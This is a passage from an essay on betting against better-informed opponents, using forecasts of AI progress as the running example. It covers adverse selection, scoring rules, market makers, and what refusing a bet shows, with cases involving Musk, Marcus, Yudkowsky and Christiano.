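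Few people trade on specialised questions like these, so informed people may make up a larger share of those who do. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices produced more accurate forecasts. They think this is because such markets attract specialists and put off casual bettors. They inferred this from prices and trades, without knowing who the bettors were, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

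### Why secrets matter less for distant questions

An insider who knows what his company will announce in the next six months knows very little about what the whole field will achieve in ten years. A simple model shows how quickly his advantage shrinks as the deadline gets further away. Suppose the capability arrives in time if the surprises in AI progress before the deadline add up to more than some threshold. The surprises are independent and about the same size from month to month, and their total follows a normal distribution. The researcher gives an 80% chance that the capability won't arrive in time. The insider's forecast differs from hers only because he already knows the surprises of the next six months.

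| Time until the deadline | Share of the variance he has already seen | Chance that he would bet against her at even money |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 20% |
| 2 years | 25% | 4.6% |
| 10 years | 5% | 0.008% |

An insider who is six months ahead of the public knows the answer to a question that closes in six months, and he will want to bet against an outsider whenever she is wrong. On a question ten years away, there is only about one chance in 12,000 that six months of private information would lower his probability from 80% to below 50%. If he offers even money on such a question, he almost certainly has some other reason, most likely that he started from a different prior.

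The model leaves out secrets that would change long-term forecasts. If a company has found a method that will double the speed of AI research for years, the next six months contain much more than 5% of what matters. Someone who believes such discoveries are common should take insiders' views of the distant future more seriously.

However, people who have worked inside these companies don't seem to know precisely what will happen in the long run. The Information reported in December 2025 that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after. An employee with secrets about the next model could add little to either estimate.

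At the time, Kalshi and Polymarket also gave an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would *announce* in 2026 that it had developed AGI. Unlike questions about the long-term future of AI, this one has a near deadline and depends on what one company decides to say. An OpenAI employee might know a good deal about that decision, even without knowing whether the system is really AGI.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

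Professional forecasters usually have the same public evidence as everyone else. Any advantage they have comes from weighing that evidence better and knowing how much confidence it deserves.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. In 2025, the institute scored the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

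Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row is AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
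| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022, a typical superforecaster would gladly have sold a typical expert a ticket paying $1 on the Olympiad result for 5 cents, and would have lost 95 cents. The expert would have been right to buy it, despite having the weaker forecasting record. But all four results probably reflect the same underestimate of how fast language models would improve, so they are not four separate failures. Forecasters have also had several years to correct that underestimate.

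The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks 339 experts for forecasts and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. In results published in late 2025, the median expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days or weeks. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but tended to expect less progress where they differed. Most of the panel's questions are about future years, so it is too early to tell which group is more accurate. The experts gave these answers before the advances of 2026.

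So the researcher has no strong reason to defer to a forecaster about AI just because the forecaster has a good record on elections and wars. The superforecasters' best-documented mistake was to doubt AI progress too much, and she might be making the same mistake. If a forecaster offers to bet that the capability will arrive, she should at least ask what changed their mind.

She can also expect a forecaster to explain his reasons for offering the bet. An insider may have a duty not to reveal his evidence, but a forecaster who relies on public information has no secret to protect. If she hears his argument and still thinks her statement is 80% likely to be true, she has much less reason to fear his offer.

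### Bets offered to people who are overconfident

A forecaster who knows little about a subject can still profit from a bet on it if he notices that the other person is too sure. Suppose someone says she is 99% certain of a prediction, and the forecaster has noticed that her predictions at that confidence level come true only 80% of the time. He can sell her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the prediction comes true. She expects to gain 9 cents, but on average she will lose 10.

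In *Betting and consent*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere says that he occasionally offers a bet to someone who claims to be 99% sure of something and whom he knows to be a much worse forecaster. He also won just over €500 from an acquaintance who believed in the QAnon conspiracy theory, in a bet on whether Donald Trump would return to office after losing the 2020 election. He made another bet with someone who showed signs of a manic episode, and cancelled it after that person lost.

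Sempere worries about whether people he considers less well calibrated than himself can properly consent to a bet with him. If they were fully informed, they would know he is better calibrated and wouldn't bet. But he thinks they can learn this only by losing, because losing money makes it harder to explain a mistake away. He describes offering a bet as telling someone that he likes them but thinks their claim is wrong or overconfident, and that he will try to take some of their money and leave them with "better models about the world". He grants that he may be the one who is wrong, but thinks this less likely.

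Sempere is describing adverse selection from the side of the person who selects the bets. The other person accepts because they don't ask why a skilled forecaster wants to bet, a mistake Ann avoids in Milgrom and Stokey's example. Sempere says he may start sending his essay to such people before betting with them. If they believed it, they would presumably refuse, and then they could no longer learn anything from the bet.

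Not all of his offers are like this. He also bets with members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, and with Daniel Filan, whom he respects and with whom he disagreed about a probability. He is completely comfortable with these bets. An offer from a forecaster could therefore mean that he takes you seriously or that he doesn't, and the price you should accept depends on which is true.

The researcher can try to work out which it is by checking how many of her past 80% claims came true. Suppose only 65% did. A ticket on her next such claim is worth about 65 cents, so she should still buy at 50 cents, but not at 75. If she has no record of her predictions, a forecaster who has read her work for years may have a better idea of her accuracy than she does.

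### Matching the suspicion to the question and the offerer

An employee's offer to bet deserves the most suspicion when the company already has the answer or will soon decide it, as with a test it has just run or a launch next month. A forecaster without inside access can know as little about such a question as the researcher does, and a good one will realize this. If a careful forecaster still offers a large bet on a launch date, the researcher might wonder whether an insider has told him something.

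When a bet is on a question ten years away, it hardly matters who offers it. Knowing what AI insiders know six months before the public would seldom change anyone's credence enough to make the bet a bad one, and professional forecasters' record on AI is too mixed for their offers to be much of a warning. An even-money bet on such a question mostly reflects different priors, so hidden information gives someone who sincerely holds a credence of 0.8 little reason to refuse it.

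The researcher's question lies between these cases, because the deadline is about two years away. In the simple model, if her colleague works at an AI company and is betting only because of what he has learned about the next six months, her ticket is worth about 41 cents on average. If he is betting only because his prior is different, it is worth 80 cents. She should buy at 50 cents unless she thinks the chance that he is betting on secret results is at least 77%. When she assumed that an informed colleague would know the outcome for certain, a 37.5% chance was enough to refuse. If he makes the same offer in the last months of 2028, she should use the 37.5% threshold again.

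## Ways of betting that protect the less informed side

So far, whether the researcher should buy her colleague's ticket has depended on a guess about what he knows. She can rely less on that guess if they bet differently. An informed person gains an advantage by choosing the price, side, question or timing of a bet, and the bet can be arranged to remove any of these choices.

### Letting the responder choose the side

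Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other picks a piece. Similarly, the colleague can name a price q for a ticket on the researcher's statement, and she can choose whether to buy it from him or sell it to him.

Suppose that after hearing his price, q, and considering why he chose it, she has credence p. She buys if p is above q and sells if p is below q, and either way she expects to gain the difference. So as long as she has updated correctly, she can't expect to lose, however much he knows.

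If she doesn't trust herself to work out what to infer from the price, she can toss a coin to choose her side. Let t be the chance that her statement is true, given everything he knows. Half the time she buys and gains t − q on average, and half the time she sells and gains q − t. These cancel, so her expected gain is zero at any price. The coin also protects her if he has picked a question on which she is badly wrong, or has slanted the wording, because she is as likely to get the good side as the bad one. It doesn't protect her if he can still influence the outcome after he learns which side she has. Because the coin chooses her side, the bet doesn't show what she believes, so it would hardly satisfy Caplan.

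Choosing the side is much less useful to someone whose credence is public and who doesn't adjust it. Suppose the researcher has said 80%, but the colleague's evidence justifies only 30%. He can name a price of 79 cents, and she will buy and lose 49 cents per ticket on average. If his evidence justified 95% instead, he could name 81 cents, and she would sell and lose 14 cents per ticket on average. He can steer her to either side by naming a price just below or just above 80 cents. Anyone who publishes forecasts has this problem, and someone who publishes dozens of them also lets the other bettor pick the question.

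She should therefore be suspicious if he hears her say 80% and then names a price of 79 cents. She can always let a coin choose her side, and he can protect himself by naming his own credence as the price, which gives both sides an expected value of zero by his estimate. If they differ only in their information and both reason carefully, neither can expect to gain, as in the no-trade theorem.

If they have different priors, the person who names the price gets most of the benefit. Suppose he sincerely thinks the chance is 40%. At 60 cents, each would expect to gain 20 cents. At 79 cents she still buys, but she expects to gain only one cent while he expects to gain 39.

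### Splitting the difference

They could instead both state their credences and bet at the midpoint. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, call this a gentleman's bet. In their model, each person's credence equals the true chance plus a random error that averages zero, and the number of tickets they trade is proportional to the gap between their credences. Person A's average gain is then

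κ(σ_B² − σ_A²)/4,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two people's errors and κ sets the scale of the bet. The more accurate person makes money even though the price is exactly halfway between them. Suppose κ is 1,000, so that a gap of 20 points means 100 tickets. If the researcher's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the colleague's 10, he gains $7.50 per bet on average. The midpoint takes away his control over the price but not the advantage of knowing more.

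In a footnote, Aldous and Bruss wonder whether a bettor might gain by misstating his credence. He can if the number of tickets is fixed. If they have agreed to trade one ticket, the colleague, who believes 40%, can claim to believe 70% and raise the price he receives from 60 cents to 75. But if they trade one ticket for every 10 points between their stated credences, the same lie cuts the trade from four tickets to one and his expected gain from 80 cents to 35. Under this rule, no lie would give him a higher expected gain than stating his true credence.

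### A price drawn at random

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method in 1964 that leaves the price to chance. A version for the researcher's bet has three steps:

1. She writes down a number d between 0 and 1.
2. A random draw picks a price q, with every price between 0 and $1 equally likely.
3. If q is below d, she buys a ticket from her colleague at q. If it is above d, she sells him one at q.

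She does best by writing down her actual credence, 0.8, which gives her an expected gain of 34 cents. If she wrote 0.7 and the draw produced 75 cents, she would have to sell a ticket for 5 cents less than she thinks it is worth. If she wrote 0.9, she might have to buy one for 85 cents. Writing d when her credence is p reduces her expected gain by (p − d)².

Because nobody chose the price, it carries no information, and nobody can set it just below her credence. But this protects her only if the colleague must trade at whatever price is drawn. Suppose he knows whether her statement is true and may withdraw after the draw. He will then trade only when he would win, and her expected gain of 34 cents becomes an expected loss of 8 cents. Writing a different number would increase that loss. The price is still random, but he now decides which prices lead to a bet, so she faces the same adverse selection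 as with an ordinary offer.

Even if he can't withdraw after the draw, he can still refuse to take part. If he knows that she will write 0.8, he expects to gain 14 cents if the statement is false and lose 46 cents if it is true. So if he knows whether it is true, he will agree only when it is false. The method works best when the other side has no private information or committed to the bet before getting any. In a laboratory, the experimenter is usually the other side.

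Experimenters also use a version with chances instead of prices. According to *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice*, David Grether first proposed it in 1981, and Edi Karni studied it formally in 2009. The researcher states her credence, and a random draw picks a chance r. If r is higher than her credence, she enters a lottery that pays $100 with chance r. Otherwise she gets $100 if her statement is true. The prize is $100 either way, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. As *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* explains, Karni assumed only that people prefer a higher chance of the larger reward.

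People still have to understand the procedure. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two forms of Karni's method in laboratory experiments. In one, participants state a number, and in the other, called the clock, the chance on offer changes gradually until they stop it. The clock measured beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive, partly because people using it were more likely to follow their best strategy.

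### Scoring rules

A scoring rule, which de Finetti came to prefer to bets, removes the opponent. A sponsor pays the researcher an amount that depends only on the number d she states and what happens. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane call a rule proper if people minimise their expected penalty by stating their actual credence, and strictly proper if no other number does as well.

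For someone with credence p, the expected penalty under de Finetti's quadratic rule is

p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = p(1 − p) + (d − p)².

Her choice of d affects only (d − p)², which is zero only when d equals p, so the rule is strictly proper. If a sponsor pays her $100 minus $100 times the penalty, she expects $84 when she states 0.8.

Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between her number and the outcome, 1 − d if the event happens and d if it doesn't, she would do best by claiming to be certain. With a belief of 0.8, her expected penalty would be 0.2 if she stated 1, and 0.32 if she stated 0.8.

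The quadratic rule also explains why lying didn't help either person in the gentleman's bet. If the researcher says 0.8, the colleague says 0.4 and each pays the other their own quadratic penalty, the result is the same as if she had bought eight-tenths of a ticket from him at 60 cents per ticket. Neither can change the other's penalty, so each does best by minimising their own. But without a sponsor, one person's gain is the other's loss, so the better informed person still has the advantage.

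Schervish and colleagues explain that de Finetti worried the prices people announce for bets might depend on what they expect their opponent to think, because the opponent chooses the side and size of the bet. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti also thought that scoring would improve psychological experiments on how people judge probabilities.

De Finetti could drop the betting opponent and still argue that credences should be consistent. Suppose a researcher gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.4 to its opposite. An opponent could sell her a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.20, and she would get back only $1. A scoring rule reveals the same mistake. Her total penalty is 0.20 if the statement is true and 1.00 if it is false. If she had said 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty would have been 0.18 or 0.98, which is lower in both cases. De Finetti proved that the two tests identify the same sets of probabilities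 as inconsistent.

He called the score "a thoroughly concrete measure of success", but Berkovitz doubts that it measures much for a single event. If the researcher's statement turns out true, someone who recklessly said 100% will score better than she does. It takes many forecasts to show which of them has the better judgment.

Scoring rules have practical drawbacks too. As *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that under the quadratic rule, someone who dislikes risk will state probabilities too close to 0.5. The incentive to be exact is also weak, since a researcher who believes 0.8 but says 0.7 loses only $1 of her expected $84. Somebody also has to fund the payments. If the colleague charged an $80 entry fee to run the scheme, he would be her opponent again, and she would have to ask why he expected to profit.

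### A market with a sponsor

If ten people answer the same question, the sponsor of a scoring rule must pay all ten and gets ten different answers. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) proposes having them revise a single probability instead. The sponsor announces an initial probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of their probability minus the score of the one it replaced. Each person in effect pays the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the initial probability to the final one, however many people take part.

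To the people taking part, this looks like a market in which a computer is always ready to buy or sell. Suppose they hold y tickets on "yes" and n tickets on "no", each of which pays $1 if it wins. In the logarithmic version, as Chen and Pennock (2012) show in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, the computer sets its charges using the cost function

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

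A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of a very small amount of "yes" is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which is 50 cents when nobody has bought anything. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes the price move less with each purchase.

Suppose b is $100. The researcher buys "yes" tickets on her statement until the price reaches 80 cents, getting about 139 tickets for $91.63. Her colleague, whose credence is 0.4, then trades until the price falls to 40 cents.

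| | If her statement is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher (moves the price from 50 to 80 cents) | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Colleague (moves the price from 80 to 40 cents) | −$69.31 | +$109.86 |
| Sponsor | +$22.31 | −$18.23 |

Tirole's no-trade argument depends on the traders' gains adding up to zero. Chen and Pennock point out that a market maker who expects to lose money makes the game positive-sum for the traders, so such reasoning no longer applies. Hanson gives the example of an event that one person knows something about and everyone else knows they know nothing about. An ordinary market can't obtain that person's information because nobody will take the other side of the bet, but a sponsor can pay for the information.

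The sponsor's loss has a limit. The market starts with C(0, 0) = b ln 2, so the traders have paid C(y, n) − b ln 2 in total. If the answer is yes, the sponsor owes them y. Since C(y, n) is always greater than y, the sponsor loses less than b ln 2, which is $69.31 in this example. The same holds if the answer is no. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that such a limit holds even if the traders are perfectly informed. The b ln 2 limit assumes a starting price of 50 cents. If the sponsor started the price at 80 cents and the answer was no, the loss could approach b ln 5, or about $161.

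This market protects the researcher from anyone who trades after her, because her result depends only on the price before and after her own trade. When her colleague pushes the price down, the sponsor bears the risk. The people whose offers the fraternity accepted on Kalshi had no such protection.

She still has to pay attention to anyone who traded before her. Suppose her colleague had already seen the test results and pushed the price down to 10 cents. If she ignored this and bought until the price reached 80 cents, she would lose about $150 if her statement was false. Chen and Pennock also say that the rule rewards honesty "myopically", meaning for someone who considers only the current trade. A person who plans to trade again might first push the price the wrong way and then profit when others follow.

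### Simpler precautions

Most people who want to settle an argument with a bet have no sponsor and don't want to work with a cost function, but they can still remove some of the dangers of betting against someone better informed.

A neutral person can choose the question and write the terms. When the colleague picked, from ten questions, the one on which the researcher was most overconfident, her expected error was 15 points. If the neutral person picks without considering either side's views, her expected error is zero again. They could also draw one of the ten at random, provided the colleague has promised to bet on whichever comes up. Neither method helps if he has secret results that bear on the question.

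Bettors can guard against secret information by agreeing on the bet before there is any evidence to hide. If a company will start training a model in the spring and test it in June, nobody knows the score in January, so a bet made then will mostly reflect different priors. Where a result may already exist, they can agree to cancel the bet if they later learn that somebody had the answer when they made it. Such a clause would have returned the stake of the computer scientist who doubted that AI would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but only because Anthropic later revealed when its model had found the algorithm. Hanson notes that open offers left standing for a long time suffer adverse selection from new public information, so they should expire within days.

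The researcher can also refuse to bet with insiders, or ask her colleague to declare whether he has seen unpublished results. He should owe her a penalty if the declaration is false. An insider who sells her a worthless ticket for $50 gains $50. If there is one chance in five that she will find out, the penalty would have to be more than $250 for the lie to be unprofitable. These measures do not exclude people who have heard a rumour from an insider but have not seen the results. By excluding insiders, she also loses what she might have learned from their offers.

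Small stakes limit how much the less informed bettor can lose and give others less reason to deceive her, but they don't improve her odds. A ticket worth 40% of its price loses 60% of the stake on average, whether it costs 50 cents or $50. If she expects to bet often, she should combine small stakes with one of the other precautions.

Finally, she can answer an offer by naming the price at which she would accept, allowing for what she would learn from his acceptance. When 20% of potential offerers knew the answer and 5% of the others would make an offer anyway, an even-money offer lowered her credence to 0.40. Even 35 cents may be too much for her to bid, because a colleague who knows that the ticket is worthless will still sell at that price, while some of those who don't know will drop out. If half of those who don't know drop out, the ticket is worth only 27 cents to her when he accepts.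 If only one in ten drops out, it is worth 38 cents, and the counter-offer makes sense.

So the price she names should be below her credence after the original offer, and how far below depends on how firmly uninformed people hold their opinions. There may be no price that works, as Ann and Ben found. In that case, she can propose different conditions, such as an even-money bet on a question that a neutral person draws from her published forecasts.

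## What a refusal shows about sincerity

Suppose the researcher turns down her colleague's ticket at 50 cents and makes no counter-offer. She explains that he works for an AI company and may have seen something she hasn't. That may be a good reason to refuse, but he can still ask her what she believes now.

### Bet or update

People who discuss rationality online have proposed a rule, "bet or update", that requires less than de Finetti required of his ideal agent. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin you lent him and looks at the result without showing you. Your credence in tails is still 0.5, but you would be foolish to let him choose a side at even money. He then offers you a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Under the rule, you can refuse the ticket only if you conclude that the chance of tails is at most 10%.

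Someone who refuses a firm offer to bet at price q because the offerer may know more should afterwards hold a credence no higher than q, as long as the bet has no other drawbacks. If her credence is still above q, she expects to gain by accepting, so her suspicion hasn't given her a reason to refuse.

The researcher can therefore defend her sincerity only by lowering her estimate. She may have meant it when she said 80%, but if she refused to buy the ticket for 50 cents out of suspicion, she should now say 50% or less, and say it to everyone. Telling her colleague that his offer has brought her down to 72% isn't enough, because at 72% she should still buy the ticket.

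Refusing a bet at extreme odds may be evidence of only a small drop in confidence. Before the 2016 US presidential election, someone who gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning refused to risk $500 to win $10. That bet breaks even at a credence of about 98%, so the refusal was at most evidence of a drop from 99% to 98%. It may not have shown even that, because a prediction market was offering better odds on Clinton at the time.

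Strictly, the refuser has to lower her credence that the *ticket* will pay. If the researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that her colleague won't pay, the ticket has only a 48% chance of paying, and she can refuse it while still giving her statement an 80% chance of being true. But this is a different defence, which he could answer by handing the money to someone they both trust.

### When nobody has made an offer

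Suppose instead that someone asks the researcher to post a price at which anyone may sell her a ticket. She can decline and still believe the probability is 80%, because posting the price would give her reason to lower that estimate only if a knowledgeable person accepted it.

In the earlier example, one colleague in ten knew the truth and the others rarely offered bets, so an offer lowered her credence to 0.55 and the absence of one raised it to about 0.82. If the same people respond to her posted price, there is a 6.5% chance that someone will sell to her. The two credences, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.8, so she would be right to keep saying 80%. She would also be right not to post a price of 75 cents, since she would lose about 20 cents on average on each ticket she bought.

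Tirole's seminar speaker, who expected only people with a counterexample to bet, is in the same position. The speaker can keep saying 90% as long as nobody offers a bet, but if someone in the audience does, the speaker has to accept it or become less confident.

Anyone who treats a refused bet as a sign of insincerity should therefore check what was refused. A firm offer states a price, a stake and terms, so the other person can accept it as it stands. Someone who says "I'll bet with anyone about anything" is inviting others to propose terms. Someone who asks "Would you bet on that?" is posing a hypothetical and hasn't committed to betting at any price. "Bet or update" applies in full only to firm offers. A challenge from someone well informed may still be a reason to reconsider, but declining it doesn't show that a person's credence is below any particular level.

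Barnett and Besiroglu posted an offer to bet against everyone who expected AGI soon. The offer had a price and terms, so it was firm for anyone who considered it. But most people who didn't accept it had probably never read it, so they didn't refuse it.

### Hanson on bets as arguments

Robin Hanson has argued that bets should persuade people for much the same reason that arguments do. People argue to change other people's minds, even though arguing takes time and effort and seldom benefits them much personally. He suggested betting for the same purpose. Other things being equal, people bet more on what they believe more strongly, so he thinks it is reasonable to be swayed by someone who is willing to pay to show a belief.

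One critic objected that if everyone knows people bet in order to persuade, bets stop being persuasive, because people will make them whatever they believe. Hanson replied that a stronger belief still makes a person willing to bet more. The cost of bluffing supports his reply. In an even-money bet with $1,000 at stake on each side, someone with a credence of 0.8 expects to win $600, while a bluffer with a credence of 0.3 expects to lose $400, though a rich bluffer might consider that cheap.

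Another critic compared two engineers who each propose a circuit. One bets that it will work, and the other supplies an analysis of it. The bet is evidence of what the first engineer believes, but the analysis is much more useful to someone who needs a working circuit. This is a good objection to using bets in place of arguments, but not to using them to test sincerity, where the only question is what the engineer believes.

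If accepting a bet is evidence of sincerity, refusing one must be evidence of insincerity, because the observer's two possible updated estimates of sincerity, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the original estimate. But one response can be much stronger evidence than the other.

### How much a refusal should raise suspicion

Suppose 1,000 people have made confident claims, and 200 of them don't believe what they said. Each receives a firm offer of a bet that would be profitable for anyone who believed their own claim. Of the 200 insincere people, 95% refuse, which is 190. If 70% of the 800 sincere people (560) also refuse, the chance that a person who refused is insincere is 190/750, or about 25%. If only 20% of the sincere people (160) refuse, the chance is 190/350, or about 54%.

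The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the refusal rate among insincere people divided by the rate among sincere people. It is 1.36 in the first case and 4.75 in the second. The table also shows how an observer should judge someone who accepts.

| Sincere people who refuse | Chance of insincerity after a refusal | Chance of insincerity after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 1.5% |
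| 70% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

In the middle row, the observer's suspicion falls from 20% to 4% after an acceptance but rises only to 25% after a refusal. So accepted bets can be persuasive, as Hanson says, even if Caplan is wrong to call people who refuse them knaves.

Nobody seems to have measured how often sincere people refuse bets, but Caplan's experience suggests that refusing is common. In a 2010 Econlib post, he answered a reader who thought that only bets of $25,000 or more would show real conviction, because a few hundred dollars is nothing to an academic. Caplan replied that academics would then be easy to bet with, but getting them to bet was "like pulling teeth". He had struggled to find anyone who would bet him $100 that the bank bailouts would lose money.

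If nine people in ten refuse a bet, and the probability that a given person is insincere starts at 20%, a refusal can raise it only to about 22% (0.2/0.9), even if every insincere person refuses. Caplan could answer that most intellectuals are bluffing, so the starting probability should be higher. That would be a reason to distrust intellectuals in general, but an individual's refusal would still add very little.

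People turn down offers about AI just as readily. One person who feared a catastrophe offered on X to take money immediately and pay back twice as much in five years, up to a total of $250,000. After almost a year, only one person had accepted, for about $30. Doubling your money in five years is a return of about 15% a year, which should appeal to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and trusts the borrower. Most people who saw the offer presumably did think it unlikely, so it is much more plausible that they didn't trust him or couldn't be bothered than that they expected a catastrophe.

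Another economist, also writing on Econlib, compared people who demand bets to schoolboys who dare a boy to pull a girl's ponytail and call him afraid when he won't. The boy may just be polite or kind. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researcher has made a claim that a bet would test, while the boy hasn't made a claim for the dare to test. But sincere people do have many motives for refusing, and each makes a refusal weaker evidence of insincerity.

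Repeated refusals are weaker evidence than independent ones would be. Someone who dislikes gambling will refuse five bets for the same reason, so the last four refusals reveal almost nothing new. If all five were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, they would raise a suspicion of 20% to about 54%.

An accuser can make a refusal more informative by removing the honest reasons for it. If the accuser lets a neutral person write the terms, keeps the stake small and has someone trustworthy hold the money, fewer sincere people will refuse. The refusal rate among them might fall from 70% towards 20%, and someone who still refused would look much more suspicious.

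### Musk's silence

Gary Marcus has twice offered Elon Musk a bet. In 2022, Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, the writer Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and other people brought the total to $500,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five tasks. Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage included four of these, and the fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

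Musk didn't respond. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were little more than "off-the-cuff hunches". This is the argument that refusing a bet shows insincerity, although a hunch can be sincere.

In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" probably around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered him another bet, for $1 million, which the investor Damion Hankejh raised to $10 million. According to Marcus, Musk didn't reply, and his staff didn't answer the *Wall Street Journal* when it asked about the bet.

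Fear of a better-informed opponent explains very little of Musk's silence. Musk ran companies that were developing AI, while Marcus was an outside critic, so Musk was much more likely to have private information. Marcus had more reason to worry about adverse selection, because an insider who knew that such a system was nearly ready could have accepted the bet and taken his money. Musk's silence was therefore only slight evidence for Marcus's side, because the money would have made so little difference to Musk.

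A general dislike of betting doesn't explain it either, if the writer and podcaster Sam Harris is right. Fortune (2025) reports Harris's account of a bet early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Musk staked $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States wouldn't see 35,000 cases. At those odds, Musk needed to be 99.9% sure to break even. Harris says that after the official count passed 35,000 deaths, he messaged Musk to ask whether that was more than 35,000 cases, and Musk never answered. But this was a private bet with a friend, whereas accepting Marcus's offer would have given a critic a great deal of publicity.

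Marcus suggested a better explanation when he wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work a human can do. On that reading, Marcus could win by finding one thing that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Even if AI had an independent 99% chance of managing each of 100 such tasks, it would manage all of them only 37% of the time. Musk may have meant something weaker, such as an AI that would beat any one person on most tests. He could then have believed his prediction and still expected to lose the bet, though he should have said what he meant.

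A reader of Marcus's newsletter set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept the offer, and Marcus reported that 93% thought he wouldn't. If that was the chance of a refusal, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that Musk was insincere should have raised it to at most 21.5% after he refused.

On Marcus's reading, Musk would have lost the 2024 bet, because 2025 ended without an AI that could do everything the best humans can. The date in the 2022 offer hasn't arrived, and AI has improved so much at programming and mathematics that the terms look far better for Musk now than they did in 2022.

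Musk's past predictions are more informative than his silence. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, points out that Musk has been predicting for about seven years that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. That is a good reason to discount the dates he gives, whether or not he believes them.

### AI researchers and commentators who gave their reasons

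Other people have explained why they didn't bet. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected fairly smooth progress. Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought that AGI could arrive abruptly. Cotra, another researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose.

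Yudkowsky answered that he had assumed a bet needed an actual disagreement. Cotra then suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky said he was nervous about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities they would assign. He expected each of them to claim the existing trend as his own prediction. He agreed with the idea in principle but was pessimistic about settling the terms.

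Christiano had made an open invitation to bet without naming a price, so "bet or update" didn't require Yudkowsky to change his mind. Yudkowsky's reasons also seem sincere, since he volunteered that he usually expects a trend to continue once people can measure it. But if that means his view predicts the same things as Christiano's for the next few years, events in those years can't count in its favour.

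In a separate exchange that year, Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a disagreement, over whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance. Christiano began below 4%, then moved to about 8% after looking through ten years of past problems. AI reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

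During that exchange, Yudkowsky said that the size of their disagreement made him nervous, and that hearing Christiano's low number had probably moved his overall estimate towards it. He still thought they should compare the estimates each had reached before hearing the other's. Treating another person's estimate as evidence is the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem, but Yudkowsky used it to explain the change in his estimate and kept looking for a bet.

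In December 2025, Bouchard gave a more extreme credence in the comments on Bouchard's own post, putting the chance of AGI within ten years at much less than 0.05%. A user called Linch asked whether Bouchard would bet on it. Bouchard replied, "In principle, of course, but how?" and said that the bet might be illegal, that there might be no way to make the loser pay, and that someone could run off with the money. Bouchard also asked why anyone would want the other side. Since that question came in a list of practical problems, it probably meant that nobody would accept the bet, not that anyone who did would know more than Bouchard. If those problems had been solved, Bouchard would gladly have bet large sums and regarded it as free money.

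Linch asked a question without naming a price, so the challenge was hypothetical. Bouchard's answer also described an acceptable bet, which most answers don't do. The answer is therefore weak evidence of insincerity at best.

Another user, Jason, pointed out that mistakes by the judge matter much more to someone with a very low credence. Suppose the judge gets the answer wrong 2% of the time. For someone who gives AGI a 50% chance, the errors cancel out. For someone who gives it 0.05%, the chance that the judge will *say* it has arrived is about 2%, or 40 times their credence. So Bouchard could sensibly refuse to sell a ticket on AGI for 1 cent. But at 5 cents, Bouchard would still expect to gain about 3 cents, and a buyer who gave AGI a 10% chance would expect to gain more than 6, so the judge's errors reduce the range of prices both would accept but don't eliminate it.

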